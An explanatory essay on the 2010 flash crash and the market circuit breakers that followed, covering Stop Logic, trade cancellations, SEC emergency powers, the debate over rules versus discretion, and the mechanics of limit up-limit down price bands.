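# Market circuit breakers after the 2010 flash crash as a model for overseeing failures that unfold in seconds

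## The crash of 6 May 2010

A market circuit breaker automatically stops or restricts trading when a measure fixed in advance, usually a fall in price, crosses a threshold. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about twenty minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, which according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) briefly erased $1 trillion of market value. No regulator stepped in, because the fall was over before one could have worked out what was happening. Regulators and exchanges responded with automatic halts, which led to the rules that now govern single stocks in the United States. How well these halts work, and how they fail, bears on other systems that can go wrong faster than people can follow, including AI systems.

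### How the market worked in 2010

An exchange keeps an order book for each security, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell, each with a price and a quantity. If the best offers to buy a stock are for 500 shares at $39.99 and 300 at $39.98, an investor who places a market order to sell 800 shares, accepting whatever price is available, uses up both, and the next seller has to accept a lower price. Liquidity is the ease of trading a security quickly without moving its price much, and it depends on depth, the quantity of orders in the book close to the current price. A market can have hardly any depth even when its volume, the number of shares or contracts that change hands, is enormous.

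Much of the depth comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and profit from the small gap between the two prices. By 2010 many of them were high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold what they buy for long. Market makers can withdraw when trading looks dangerous, but some had a duty to show prices on both sides of the market at all times. A firm with this duty that wanted out could post stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at a penny or to sell at $100,000, which met the requirement but which the firm never expected anyone to accept.

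Ordinary investors often leave stop-loss orders with their brokers. A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell when the price falls to a level the investor has chosen. The sale can push the price low enough to trigger another investor's stop-loss order, and the process can repeat as the price falls further.

The crash began in the futures market rather than the stock market. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, and trades electronically at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as a hedge, which is quicker than selling the shares one company at a time. Investors can also buy the whole index through an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose shares trade like any other. The most active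 ETF in 2010 was SPY. The prices of the E-mini, SPY and the 500 underlying shares should move together. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from gaps between related prices, keep them together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling whichever is more expensive. Their trades can spread a fall from futures in Chicago to shares in New York within moments.

Shares, unlike the E-mini, traded in many places at once. Several exchanges, private trading systems and brokers dealt in the same stocks under different rules, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed its trading in a stock that moved too sharply, while other venues carried on at full speed. An exchange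 could also stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly took more than a second to answer, a remedy called self-help.

### The afternoon, minute by minute

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the staffs of two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, released on 30 September 2010. Its executive summary, reprinted in the Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), gives the times of most of the sequence to the second. All times here are New York time.

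On 6 May, news about the European debt crisis raised the cost of insuring against a Greek default, and at about 1 p.m. the euro began to drop sharply against the dollar and the yen. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5% and the VIX, an index of expected volatility, had risen 22.5% since the opening. Buy orders in the E-mini's book had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion. Buy-side depth in SPY, which had been far smaller to begin with, had fallen by about a fifth. In staff slides that the SEC (2010) showed later that month, the S&P 500 was down 1.78% at 2:00 and 4.35% at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall.

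At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The report does not name the company, but PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010), citing an Associated Press source, identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company could have used an intermediary or entered the orders by hand, but it chose an algorithm that aimed to supply 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The algorithm sold all 75,000 contracts in twenty minutes. The company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier program, which combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account.

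The choice of volume as a guide for selling was critical. Volume can rise because new buyers have arrived, in which case a seller can safely go faster. It can also rise because a few traders are rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves, and a program that tracks only volume cannot distinguish the two cases.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely held more than three or four thousand, long or short, so they had little room to buy more. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while trading nearly 140,000 in all, over a third of total volume. The selling program responded to the extra volume by sending orders faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper contracts and sold SPY and individual shares against them, and SPY also fell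 about 3%.

In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. Under the sell program's 9% volume rule, those trades allowed it to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts, although the high-frequency traders had absorbed only about 200. Buy-side depth in the E-mini was down to about $58 million, less than 1% of its morning level. The price fell a further 1.7% in about fifteen seconds, to its low of 1056.

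At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. The selling program kept going until about 2:51 as the market rose.

Some stocks in the index kept falling while the index itself recovered. By about 2:45 p.m., many market makers' automated systems had paused because prices had moved further than their owners had allowed for. Some firms resumed trading with wider gaps between their buying and selling prices or with smaller offers, and a significant number left the market. Others switched to manual trading but could keep up with only some of their securities, since volume had risen nearly tenfold. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending most of them to the exchanges, where the orders competed for the few remaining offers. Falling prices also triggered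 stop-loss orders.

Where order books were emptiest, sell orders used up every genuine bid and then traded against the stub quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a penny. Buy orders also reached stub quotes, and some shares traded at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, many of them for small investors, went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening.

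The crash hit some securities much harder than others. About two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below that price. ETFs fared far worse than company shares and made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. By 3:00 most prices had nearly recovered, and the main indices closed about 3% down on the day. The market-wide halt, the only rule that could have stopped all share trading at once, never triggered.

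### The dispute over causes

Many people at first blamed high-frequency traders, until the staff report appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010). Some analysts pointed to the yen, others to a hedge fund's large purchase of options. The data firm Nanex argued that some traders had flooded the exchanges with quotes to slow down their competitors. According to the final report, the chain of events began with the sale of 75,000 contracts in a market already under stress. On releasing the report, Schapiro and Gensler (2010) said in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that it "identifies what happened". Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, was more guarded. He wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", though he too wrote that the markets went into shock when the program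 ran.

CME Group responded to the regulators' report the day it was published. It said the program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on 6 May and less than 9% of volume while the program was running. It also said that more than half were sold as the market rose, and that the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes before the low. CME Group had an interest in the matter, since the program had traded on its exchange and the same statement maintained that its markets had "functioned properly". But its figures fit the regulators' report, in which the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, leaving 40,000 for the recovery.

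The two sides disagree about which number measures the program's effect. A one-way seller's share of volume understates its effect when other firms are passing the same contracts back and forth. If 140,000 contracts were a third of trading between 2:41 and 2:44, total volume was about 420,000, and 5% of that is still about 20,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 the E-mini's book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts. The regulators preferred to count the net positions of what they called fundamental traders, who trade to change their holdings rather than to earn the spread. From 2:32 to 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were more than the difference.

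That is a good argument that the program contributed heavily to the crash, but a weaker one that it caused the crash. Other fundamental sellers accounted for more than half of the 80,000 contracts. In the previous twelve months the E-mini market had absorbed two programs of equal or larger size without a comparable crash, and on 6 May it had lost more than half of its depth before the program started. If CME Group's figure of under 5% is right, the program, which aimed at 9%, had also fallen well behind a market that was accelerating for other reasons. The program looks like one of several pressures that together overwhelmed the market, and no record of the day can establish whether prices would have held without it.

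The CME's audit trail gives a more detailed record of the high-frequency traders. It identifies the account behind every E-mini trade, puts the trades within each second in order, and marks which side took up an order already in the book. It shows that these firms traded on the day of the crash much as they had on the three days before, taking up existing orders when the price was about to move and keeping their holdings near a target. During the fall, this pattern appears to have made matters worse, because firms that had bought from the big sellers then competed with them for the remaining buyers. This required no change of strategy or intention to disrupt the market. The audit trail is strong evidence of who traded what, and in which order. But it covers only futures, so it reveals little about why some stocks fell to a penny, and like the staff report, it cannot show what would have happened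 without the sell program.

In April 2015 United States authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could trade on them. Traders call this spoofing. The orders make it look as if more people want to sell, and other traders' programs react. The charges covered several years of trading, including 6 May 2010, and the authorities alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

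Navinder Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not that he caused the crash. According to the CFTC, he switched off his main program at about 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest minutes of the fall. His orders may well have helped thin the market and push prices down earlier in the afternoon, but it is hard to see how they could explain the hot-potato trading at 2:45 or the trades at stub quotes that followed.

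### What anyone knew at the time

The people who had to act at 2:45 had none of this information. As CME Group noted, nobody else in the market knew the size of the program. Traders whose systems had just paused themselves saw prices that made no sense, and many first checked whether the data was wrong. They also had to consider that exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them with unmatched positions. According to the CFTC and SEC, a number of firms saw prices falling across so many kinds of security that they feared a "cataclysmic event" they had not yet heard of. Leaving the market was sensible for a firm that believed this, but each departure left fewer orders on the books.

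The regulators could not quickly explain the crash either. Trades took microseconds, but the CFTC and SEC conceded in May that trading data was not collected in a standardised or fully automated way, and that reconstructing even a few hours meant checking millions of trades. Five days after the crash, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, Chilton (2010) was still asking what had happened, and called "we don't know" an unacceptable answer. A week later the preliminary report offered six working hypotheses and findings. Staff had found no sign of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule out any of them. They already knew about a trader who had entered the market at around 2:32, sold as the price fell and kept selling as it recovered, but had not yet decided how much that mattered. The final report came out at the end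 of September, 147 days after the E-mini collapse, which had lasted four and a half minutes.

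## Rules fixed in advance against decisions made in the moment

A rule-based halt is triggered automatically by a published threshold. A discretionary halt is decided on by an official or an exchange as events unfold. The same halt can involve both, since a rule can determine when it begins and a person when it ends, or the reverse. On 6 May 2010, the markets went through most of the possible combinations in about fifteen minutes.

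Regulators had long used both preset rules and decisions made in the moment to halt trading. The *Report on Trading Halts and Market Closures* (2002) from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, distinguished halts that concern a company's own affairs from halts that respond to disorderly trading. A person has to judge whether a merger rumour matters enough to stop trading in a company's shares, but a computer can measure a fall in price. When the fall takes less than a second, only a computer can respond in time.

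### The five-second pause in the E-mini

The clearest rule-based halt of the day came in the E-mini. The CME's trading system had a safeguard, Stop Logic, against chain reactions of stop-loss orders. Before matching stop orders, the system calculated the prices at which they would trade. If those prices lay beyond a set distance, it stopped matching orders for a few seconds. In the E-mini the distance was 6 index points and the pause lasted 5 seconds. During the pause traders could change and cancel orders and enter new ones other than market orders.

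Terrence Duffy, CME Group's executive chairman, described the sequence to a House subcommittee five days after the crash, in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). At 2:45:27 p.m. the contract was trading just under 1070. Several firms sold it down to 1062, where a stop order for 150 contracts took the price to 1058.25 and set off another of the same size, which took it to 1056. In all, the price fell 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. The last 6 points took 5 milliseconds, according to Craig Donohue, CME Group's chief executive, in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). The gap between the best bid and the best offer, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5 points, which Duffy (2010) told senators lasted less than a millisecond.

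Stop Logic paused trading at 2:45:28. Trading resumed five seconds later at 1056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1097. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody could have made the decision to pause by hand.

It is harder to tell whether the pause caused the rebound. In May Duffy said only that the pause had "positively influenced" the recovery, but by October CME Group was saying it had led to the rally that restored equilibrium in the share market. The timing supports the company's claim. The E-mini had been falling steeply for several minutes before the pause, and its price did not go below 1056 again that afternoon. Some individual stocks, which had no comparable safeguard, kept falling for minutes.

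But Duffy himself testified that buyers returned just before the pause. When the second stop order reached 1056, he said, several firms began buying again and absorbed the selling, and the price started to rise from its low. Trading restarted only 0.75 points above that low, so almost the whole rise took place in ordinary trading after the pause.

SPY, the S&P 500 fund, complicates the comparison between the E-mini and shares. In May Duffy said the "cash market" had continued its steep decline after the E-mini stopped falling. In June Donohue narrowed this to certain individual stocks, and said that SPY had also turned at about 2:45:28, although no rule paused it. Arbitrageurs may have carried the recovery from futures into SPY, which would support CME Group's account. Or buyers may have decided at the same moment that both were too cheap, which would count against that account.

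The pause could still have helped. The E-mini's book had almost no buy orders left, and the mutual fund company's selling program was only about half finished. Five seconds was long enough for other firms' programs to send in new bids. The pause also interrupted the rapid trading among high-frequency firms, which was generating volume that the selling program followed. The CFTC and SEC noted that Stop Logic had paused the E-mini several times in similar conditions in the autumn of 2008. Those episodes are the natural comparison, but there is no matching case in which the same fall continued without a pause. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the pause probably made a turn that had already begun more likely to last.

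Three researchers in Singapore were more doubtful about stopping one market at a time. In *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010?* (2011), Lee, Cheng and Koh noted that the link between futures and shares broke during the E-mini pause because arbitrageurs had no futures trades to work with. In an earlier study, they had simulated a market of computer traders, including trend-followers, market makers and small investors who placed random orders. When they changed the trading rules mid-session, liquidity suffered both when the traders adjusted to the new rules and when they adjusted back. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in a real market, because its designers choose how the traders behave. Any damage in the E-mini lasted no longer than the five-second pause, and the researchers' concern applies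 better to the share market.

### Slower trading and self-help in the share market

Under the NYSE's own rule, a stock whose price moved far enough reached a "liquidity replenishment point", and the exchange switched its trading in that stock from automatic matching to a manual auction. A designated market maker, the firm responsible for orderly trading in the stock, then looked for more buyers or sellers before automatic trading resumed. A published threshold therefore started the slowdown, and a person helped end it. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, compared the mechanism to a speed bump in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010). On a volatile day a stock could stay in the slow mode for a long time, or leave it only to hit another replenishment point.

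The CME's pause stopped all trading in the E-mini, but the NYSE's rule slowed trading on only one of several venues. A seller in a hurry could send the order to another exchange, where there might be hardly any bids. Donohue argued that this is what happened, and gave the times for three companies, including Procter & Gamble and Accenture. The NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the stock fell for another 83 seconds to its low of $39.37. It slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, and the trades at a penny came 104 seconds later.

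His third example does not fit. 3M reached its low of $67.98 at 2:45:47, nearly five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it at 2:50:36, so the slow mode did not cause the fall. The other two cases are consistent with his argument, but the selling may have been heavy enough to overwhelm the bids anyway. In May, some market participants told the regulators' staffs that the slow mode had driven orders away, while others said it had drawn in buyers who absorbed part of the selling. Schapiro still took neither side in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), her testimony to senators two weeks after the crash.

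A rule allowed an exchange to declare self-help and bypass a rival that was slow to respond, but left the decision to the exchange. In the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges declared self-help against NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange under the same ownership as the NYSE. They stopped sending it orders and could ignore its prices. NYSE Arca maintained that it had no systems problem that justified this.

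Each of the two exchanges had a sensible reason to stop sending orders to NYSE Arca, since the one-second limit is a very long wait in automated trading. But NYSE Arca was the main listing exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds, and the CFTC and SEC asked in May whether the loss of access to its order book had hit those funds especially hard. That would help explain why the funds fared so much worse than company shares. The agencies gave no figure for the orders that would otherwise have reached NYSE Arca, so the suggestion remained a hypothesis.

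Trading firms' own systems paused automatically, acting as private circuit breakers, and each firm's staff then decided whether to resume trading. Schapiro acknowledged that firms that withdrew may have acted properly under the rules of the time. The CME's public halt stopped buyers and sellers together and left their orders in the book, but when a market maker paused, its bids disappeared while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Traders outside the firm did not know its threshold, so they could not allow for it.

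### Cancelling trades after the close

Officials made the last important decision of the day after the market had calmed. Exchanges may cancel a clearly erroneous trade, one so far from the prevailing price that they treat it as a mistake. In 2010 their rules gave officials discretion over the standard for an event that affected many stocks at once. As the markets closed on 6 May, officials from the different exchanges settled on the 60% threshold. Schapiro put the number of securities affected at 286 on 11 May and at 326 on 20 May. Several options exchanges also cancelled trades on 7 May.

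The cancellations rescued investors who had sold at a penny. An investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got nothing back, and nobody could have known during the crash which trades would be cancelled. That uncertainty mattered most to the firms whose buying could have ended the fall. Suppose a stock traded at $40 at 2:40. A firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 and sold them a few seconds later at $20, for a profit of $5,000. The exchanges cancelled the purchase because it was 62.5% below the earlier price, but they let the sale stand because it was only 50% below. The firm now owed 1,000 shares it did not have, and with the price back at $40, it had to spend $40,000 to deliver what it had sold for $20,000. Lee and colleagues warned that the cancellations would make market makers less willing to step in the next time.

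The CME cancelled no trades on 6 May. It published a range for each product within which it would not cancel trades. For the E-mini, the range was 6 points in either direction, the same distance that triggered a Stop Logic pause. The pause therefore began at about the point where traders would otherwise have had to worry that their trades might be cancelled.

The share exchanges also moved towards fixed rules for cancelling trades, which they proposed in June and the SEC approved on 10 September 2010. In events involving five to twenty stocks, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from a reference price, usually the last sale before the disruption. In events involving more than twenty stocks, the threshold would be 30%. On a day like 6 May, the exchanges would therefore cancel trades at half the distance their officials had chosen that day, and traders would know the threshold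 beforehand.

### How long each reaction took

The table shows the rules and the decisions on the same scale, measured from the E-mini's low. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the release dates of the two staff reports.

| Reaction | What produced it | Time after the E-mini's low at 2:45:28 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| CME pauses the E-mini, after a fall lasting half a second | Rule | Less than a second |
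| E-mini restarts at 1056.75 | Rule | About 5 seconds |
| NYSE slows trading in Procter & Gamble | Rule | 24 seconds |
| NYSE slows trading in Accenture | Rule | 42 seconds |
| E-mini reaches 1097 | Traders' orders | About 3 minutes |
| NYSE slows trading in 3M | Rule | 5 minutes 8 seconds |
| Exchanges agree which trades to cancel | Decision | More than an hour |
| SEC chairman meets the heads of the exchanges | Decision | 4 days |
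| Staffs publish preliminary findings | Investigation | 12 days |
| SEC approves a five-minute pause for single stocks | Decision | 35 days |
| Staffs publish the final report | Investigation | 147 days |

The fall in share indices left very little time to intervene. By Schapiro's figures, the Dow was down 3.9% at 2:42 and 9.16% at 2:47, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. To stop the fall by hand, an official would have had to notice it, rule out a fault in the data, reach the exchanges and give the order in under five minutes.

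### The SEC's emergency powers

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days. The SEC can also suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 calendar days, but only after it has notified the President and the President has replied that he or she does not disapprove. In an emergency, which the Act defines to include sudden and excessive swings in share prices generally, the SEC can impose or change market rules by order for up to ten business days, and can extend the order to 30 calendar days at most. It can do all of this without the public notice and comment that ordinary rule-making requires.

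On 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the SEC used its emergency power to ban short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares, in 799 financial companies. The ban took effect immediately. Three days is fast for a government, and it was quick enough for a crisis that went on for weeks, whether or not the ban itself was a good idea.

On 6 May, a response in three minutes could have done more harm than no response. An order to stop all trading at 2:47 would have held the Dow at its low just as buyers were returning. A stop ordered from Washington would also have needed the President's answer on a question that the SEC's own staff could not have briefed him on. The Act sets no minimum time for these steps, but each one needs a person who understands what is happening.

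Schapiro's immediate measures were meant to shorten those steps. From 10 May, SEC staff worked on site at all the major markets. At the SEC's request, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, opened a permanent telephone line between the exchanges. Exchanges had used such lines in earlier volatile periods and had shared a messaging system since the crash of October 1987. A standing line could save the minutes officials would spend finding one another, but they would still have to judge whether a fall was a mistake or the start of a real collapse.

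### The argument for discretion

A rule's speed is a decisive advantage only if an official with enough time would decide no better. *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (1995), the standard theoretical treatment, by the finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, argues that the official would decide better. As Kim, Yagüe and Yang (2003) summarise it in *Trading Halts or Price Limits*, officials with discretion can consider liquidity and volatility as well as the size of a price move, so they can halt trading at better moments than a price threshold would. A threshold treats a 10% fall justified by bad news the same as a 10% fall caused by an empty order book.

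Halts left to an official's discretion are also harder to anticipate, because no published threshold triggers them. With a published threshold, anyone can see how close a price is to it, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell first, which is known as the magnet effect.

Telser argued in 1981 that price limits were better than discretionary halts because traders could foresee them, though he offered neither a formal model nor a test. Whether predictability helps depends on how traders use it. A published rule steadies the market if knowing when trading will stop lets traders plan and leave their bids in place, but it speeds up the fall if they rush to get out before the halt.

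Kim and colleagues tried to compare the two approaches in Spain, which used both at once. The regulator could suspend any stock for as long as it thought necessary, while a fixed rule kept most stocks within 15% of the previous day's close. After suspensions, volatility stayed level and the gap between bids and offers narrowed. After a stock hit a price limit, volatility rose, and the gap widened if it was the lower limit.

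The result favours discretion, but suspensions also differed from price limits in other ways. The regulator usually gave a reason for a suspension and could ask the company for information, whereas nobody had to explain why a stock had hit its limit. Suspended companies were also larger and more heavily traded. A suspension stopped trading completely, while a stock at its limit could go on trading at the limit price. The advantage may have come from the news that came out during a suspension rather than from the official's choice of when to stop trading. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Coursey and Dyl (1990), prices instead adjusted to news fastest with no restriction, more slowly with price limits, and most slowly with halts. All the traders had the same information, which is seldom true in a real market.

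Discretion has a further drawback when the people who use it do not explain their decisions. In *Why can't I trade?* (2018), Marshall, Rogers and Zechman studied halts that United States exchanges called in individual stocks between 2012 and 2015. There were at least five halts on 97% of trading days, and they accompanied price moves of 11% on average. Investors knew little about the reasons for them.

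Schapiro made a simpler case for human judgement, telling the House subcommittee that automated systems follow their code whatever the outcome, while a person would probably have refused to sell a $40 share for a penny. That is surely right for a single order, but the firms that switched to manual trading that afternoon could not keep up.

Stop Logic also weakens the theoretical case for discretion, because its rule used more than the price. It calculated how the waiting stop orders would affect the market. Traders could not see one another's stop orders, so they could not easily tell how close a pause was. A rule can therefore have some of the merits that Subrahmanyam found in discretion, if a computer can measure the relevant facts. Officials keep the advantage when a computer cannot, as with a rumour, a war or suspected errors in the data.

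### Deliberation before and after

People still make the decisions under fixed rules, but they make them in advance. Before 6 May, when they had time to argue about the settings, CME staff chose the E-mini's six-point threshold and five-second pause, and picked different settings for other products. CME also kept revising its other limits. In 1998 it had limits on index futures at falls of 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10%, with a daily maximum of 20%. It dropped the 2.5% limit in 2001, and in 2008 replaced the rest with the 10%, 20% and 30% thresholds that the NYSE used.

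Work on rules fixed in advance resumed quickly after the crash. Chilton, the CFTC commissioner, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. Within two weeks, the exchanges and FINRA filed proposals for a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% in five minutes, and the SEC approved the rules on 10 June. The proposals led to a debate that nobody would have had time for at 2:45 on the day of the crash. Donohue objected that pauses in single stocks could disrupt trading in the index as a whole. Exxon alone made up about 3% of the S&P 500, the fifty largest companies made up about half, and the firms that calculate indices had not yet worked out how to handle paused shares. Donohue wanted new market-wide thresholds at the same time.

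The SEC approved the pause as a pilot to run until 10 December 2010, so regulators had to review it before it could continue. In its 2013 *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, the CFTC said more generally that safeguards that had relied on human judgement and speed needed re-examining now that machines did the trading.

The June rules also left a little room for judgement during the event. After the five-minute pause, the exchange that listed the stock could delay the reopening if it found a significant imbalance between buy and sell orders. Ten minutes after the pause began, though, the other exchanges could start trading the stock without waiting for it.

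## Price bands and trading pauses for single stocks

The single-stock circuit breakers of June 2010 paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price rose or fell 10% within five minutes. The pause applied on every venue at once, unlike the NYSE's slow mode on 6 May. Schapiro said it would give buyers and sellers time to trade at rational prices (Barr, 2010, *SEC administers a flash crash antidote*). In September the SEC extended the breakers from S&P 500 stocks to the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, and to some ETFs.

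These breakers responded to the prices of individual trades, so one bad trade could pause a stock. They tripped for the first time in mid-June, when an erroneous trade took Washington Post shares from $460 to $919.18. About two weeks later, Citigroup was trading at around $3.80 when an order went through at $3.31, a fall of nearly 13%, and its shares were paused too. Exchanges cancelled the trades in both cases. Moore (2010), in *Circuit breakers, yes. But how about the market breakers?*, counted both pauses as successes because neither glitch grew into a panic. That may be right, but neither company had given investors any reason to buy or sell, and everyone who wanted to trade the stock had to wait because of somebody else's mistake.

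A breaker based on trades also acts too late for the investor who makes the bad trade. Suppose the last genuine bid for a $40 stock is at $39, and the only order below it is a stub quote at a penny. A large market order to sell uses up the $39 bid, and the rest trades at a penny. The breaker trips only after that trade. Officials still have to cancel it, with the same uncertainty that cancellations caused on 6 May. *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, a set of slides by the finance scholar Moise, also lists too many halts in large stocks and poor auctions when trading restarted as problems.

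The exchanges and FINRA filed a plan to replace the single-stock breakers in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a pilot on 31 May 2012. The new system, limit up-limit down (LULD), bars trades in a stock outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the band's edge. It began to replace the breakers on 8 April 2013, according to Markets Media's *The Real Impact of Limit Up-Limit Down* (2013).

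### How the band follows the price

The price band is a range around a reference price, which is the average price of trades in the stock over the previous five minutes. The exchanges and FINRA run the plan together through a committee, and the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the calculation:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

Two data processors combine the quotes and trades of all venues into common feeds. They also calculate each band to the nearest cent and publish it, and every venue must have procedures to prevent trades outside it. A stock therefore has the same band everywhere, but a processor's error also reaches every venue, as happened in 2024 when some bands were miscalculated.

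The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its closing price the day before. Tier 1 covers stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, plus exchange-traded products (mostly ETFs) that trade more than $2 million a day on average. Tier 2 covers nearly everything else. Leveraged products, which multiply the daily movement of an index or a stock, are all in Tier 2 however heavily they trade. The plan excludes options, rights and warrants, and, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, unlisted shares.

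| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

Cheap stocks need wider percentage bands because a few cents is a large percentage of their price. For a stock at 50 cents, 75% would be 37.5 cents, so the lower 15-cent limit applies and the band runs from 35 to 65 cents. In the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is heaviest, the percentages double for all Tier 1 securities and for Tier 2 securities at $3 or less.

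A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25 has a price band of $23.75 to $26.25, or $1.25 either way. The processors keep recalculating the five-minute average, but they replace the reference price only if it has been in effect for at least 30 seconds and the new average differs from it by at least 1%. The band therefore stays there until the average reaches $24.75 or $25.25. A new reference price of $24.75 would move the band to between $23.51 and $25.99.

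Because the reference price follows the market, whether a stock reaches its band depends on how fast its price moves. If a stock falls steadily and trades evenly, its five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes earlier. To get 5% below that average, it has to lose about 2% a minute, or 10% in five minutes, which was the threshold of the 2010 breakers. The delay in updating the reference price makes the true figure a little lower. A sudden drop reaches the band at 5%. A stock that loses a third of its value over an afternoon may never reach its band.

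### From the edge of the band to a pause

Suppose sellers of the $25 stock use up every bid down to $23.75, the lower edge of its price band. They can still offer shares at $23.75, but they cannot accept the best remaining bid, $23.50, because trades below the band are prohibited. The stock enters a limit state when the lowest offer across all exchanges equals the lower edge of the band. The same happens in a rise when the highest bid equals the upper edge, here $26.25.

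A limit state lasts at most 15 seconds. Trading inside the band continues, so anyone who thinks the stock is cheap at $23.75 can buy it. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, the limit state ends. If the offer is still there after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock must declare a trading pause, which stops trading in it everywhere for five minutes.

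Trading then restarts with a reopening auction, which collects orders and finds one price for all of them. Suppose sellers have offered 5,000 shares at any price, 3,000 at $22.50 or more and 4,000 at $23.50 or more. Buyers want 2,000 shares at up to $23.50, 6,000 at up to $22.50 and 5,000 at up to $21. Only 2,000 shares would trade at $23.50, and only 5,000 at $21. At $22.50 there are 8,000 shares on each side. An auction that matches as many shares as possible would reopen the stock at that price, $1.25 below the old band.

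The listing exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. If a pause runs into the last ten minutes of the trading day, the stock does not reopen, and the exchange tries to match the remaining orders at the close. Moise notes that the five-minute average does not apply right after a reopening, when there are no recent trades to average.

In the $25 stock, the best offer might be $26.00, inside the band, while the best bid is $23.50, outside it. The price is not forced to the edge of the band, but there are no bids within it. The committee calls this a straddle state. It can last indefinitely, and the listing exchange may pause trading but does not have to. The committee counted 1,038,459 straddle states in 2025 and attributes them mainly to wide quotes at the opening. By its own counts, only a third occurred in the first fifteen minutes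 of the day, though that is still a large share for such a short period.

### Blocking a trade or reacting to it

With today's percentages and a reference price of $460, the buyer of Washington Post shares could have paid no more than $483, so the trade at $919.18 that officials had to cancel would not have happened. Selling at $483 would have been an easy profit for anyone who owned the shares, and computers would probably have sold to the mistaken buyer within a fraction of a second, ending the limit state without a trading pause. Citigroup, with a reference price of $3.80, could not have traded below $3.61.

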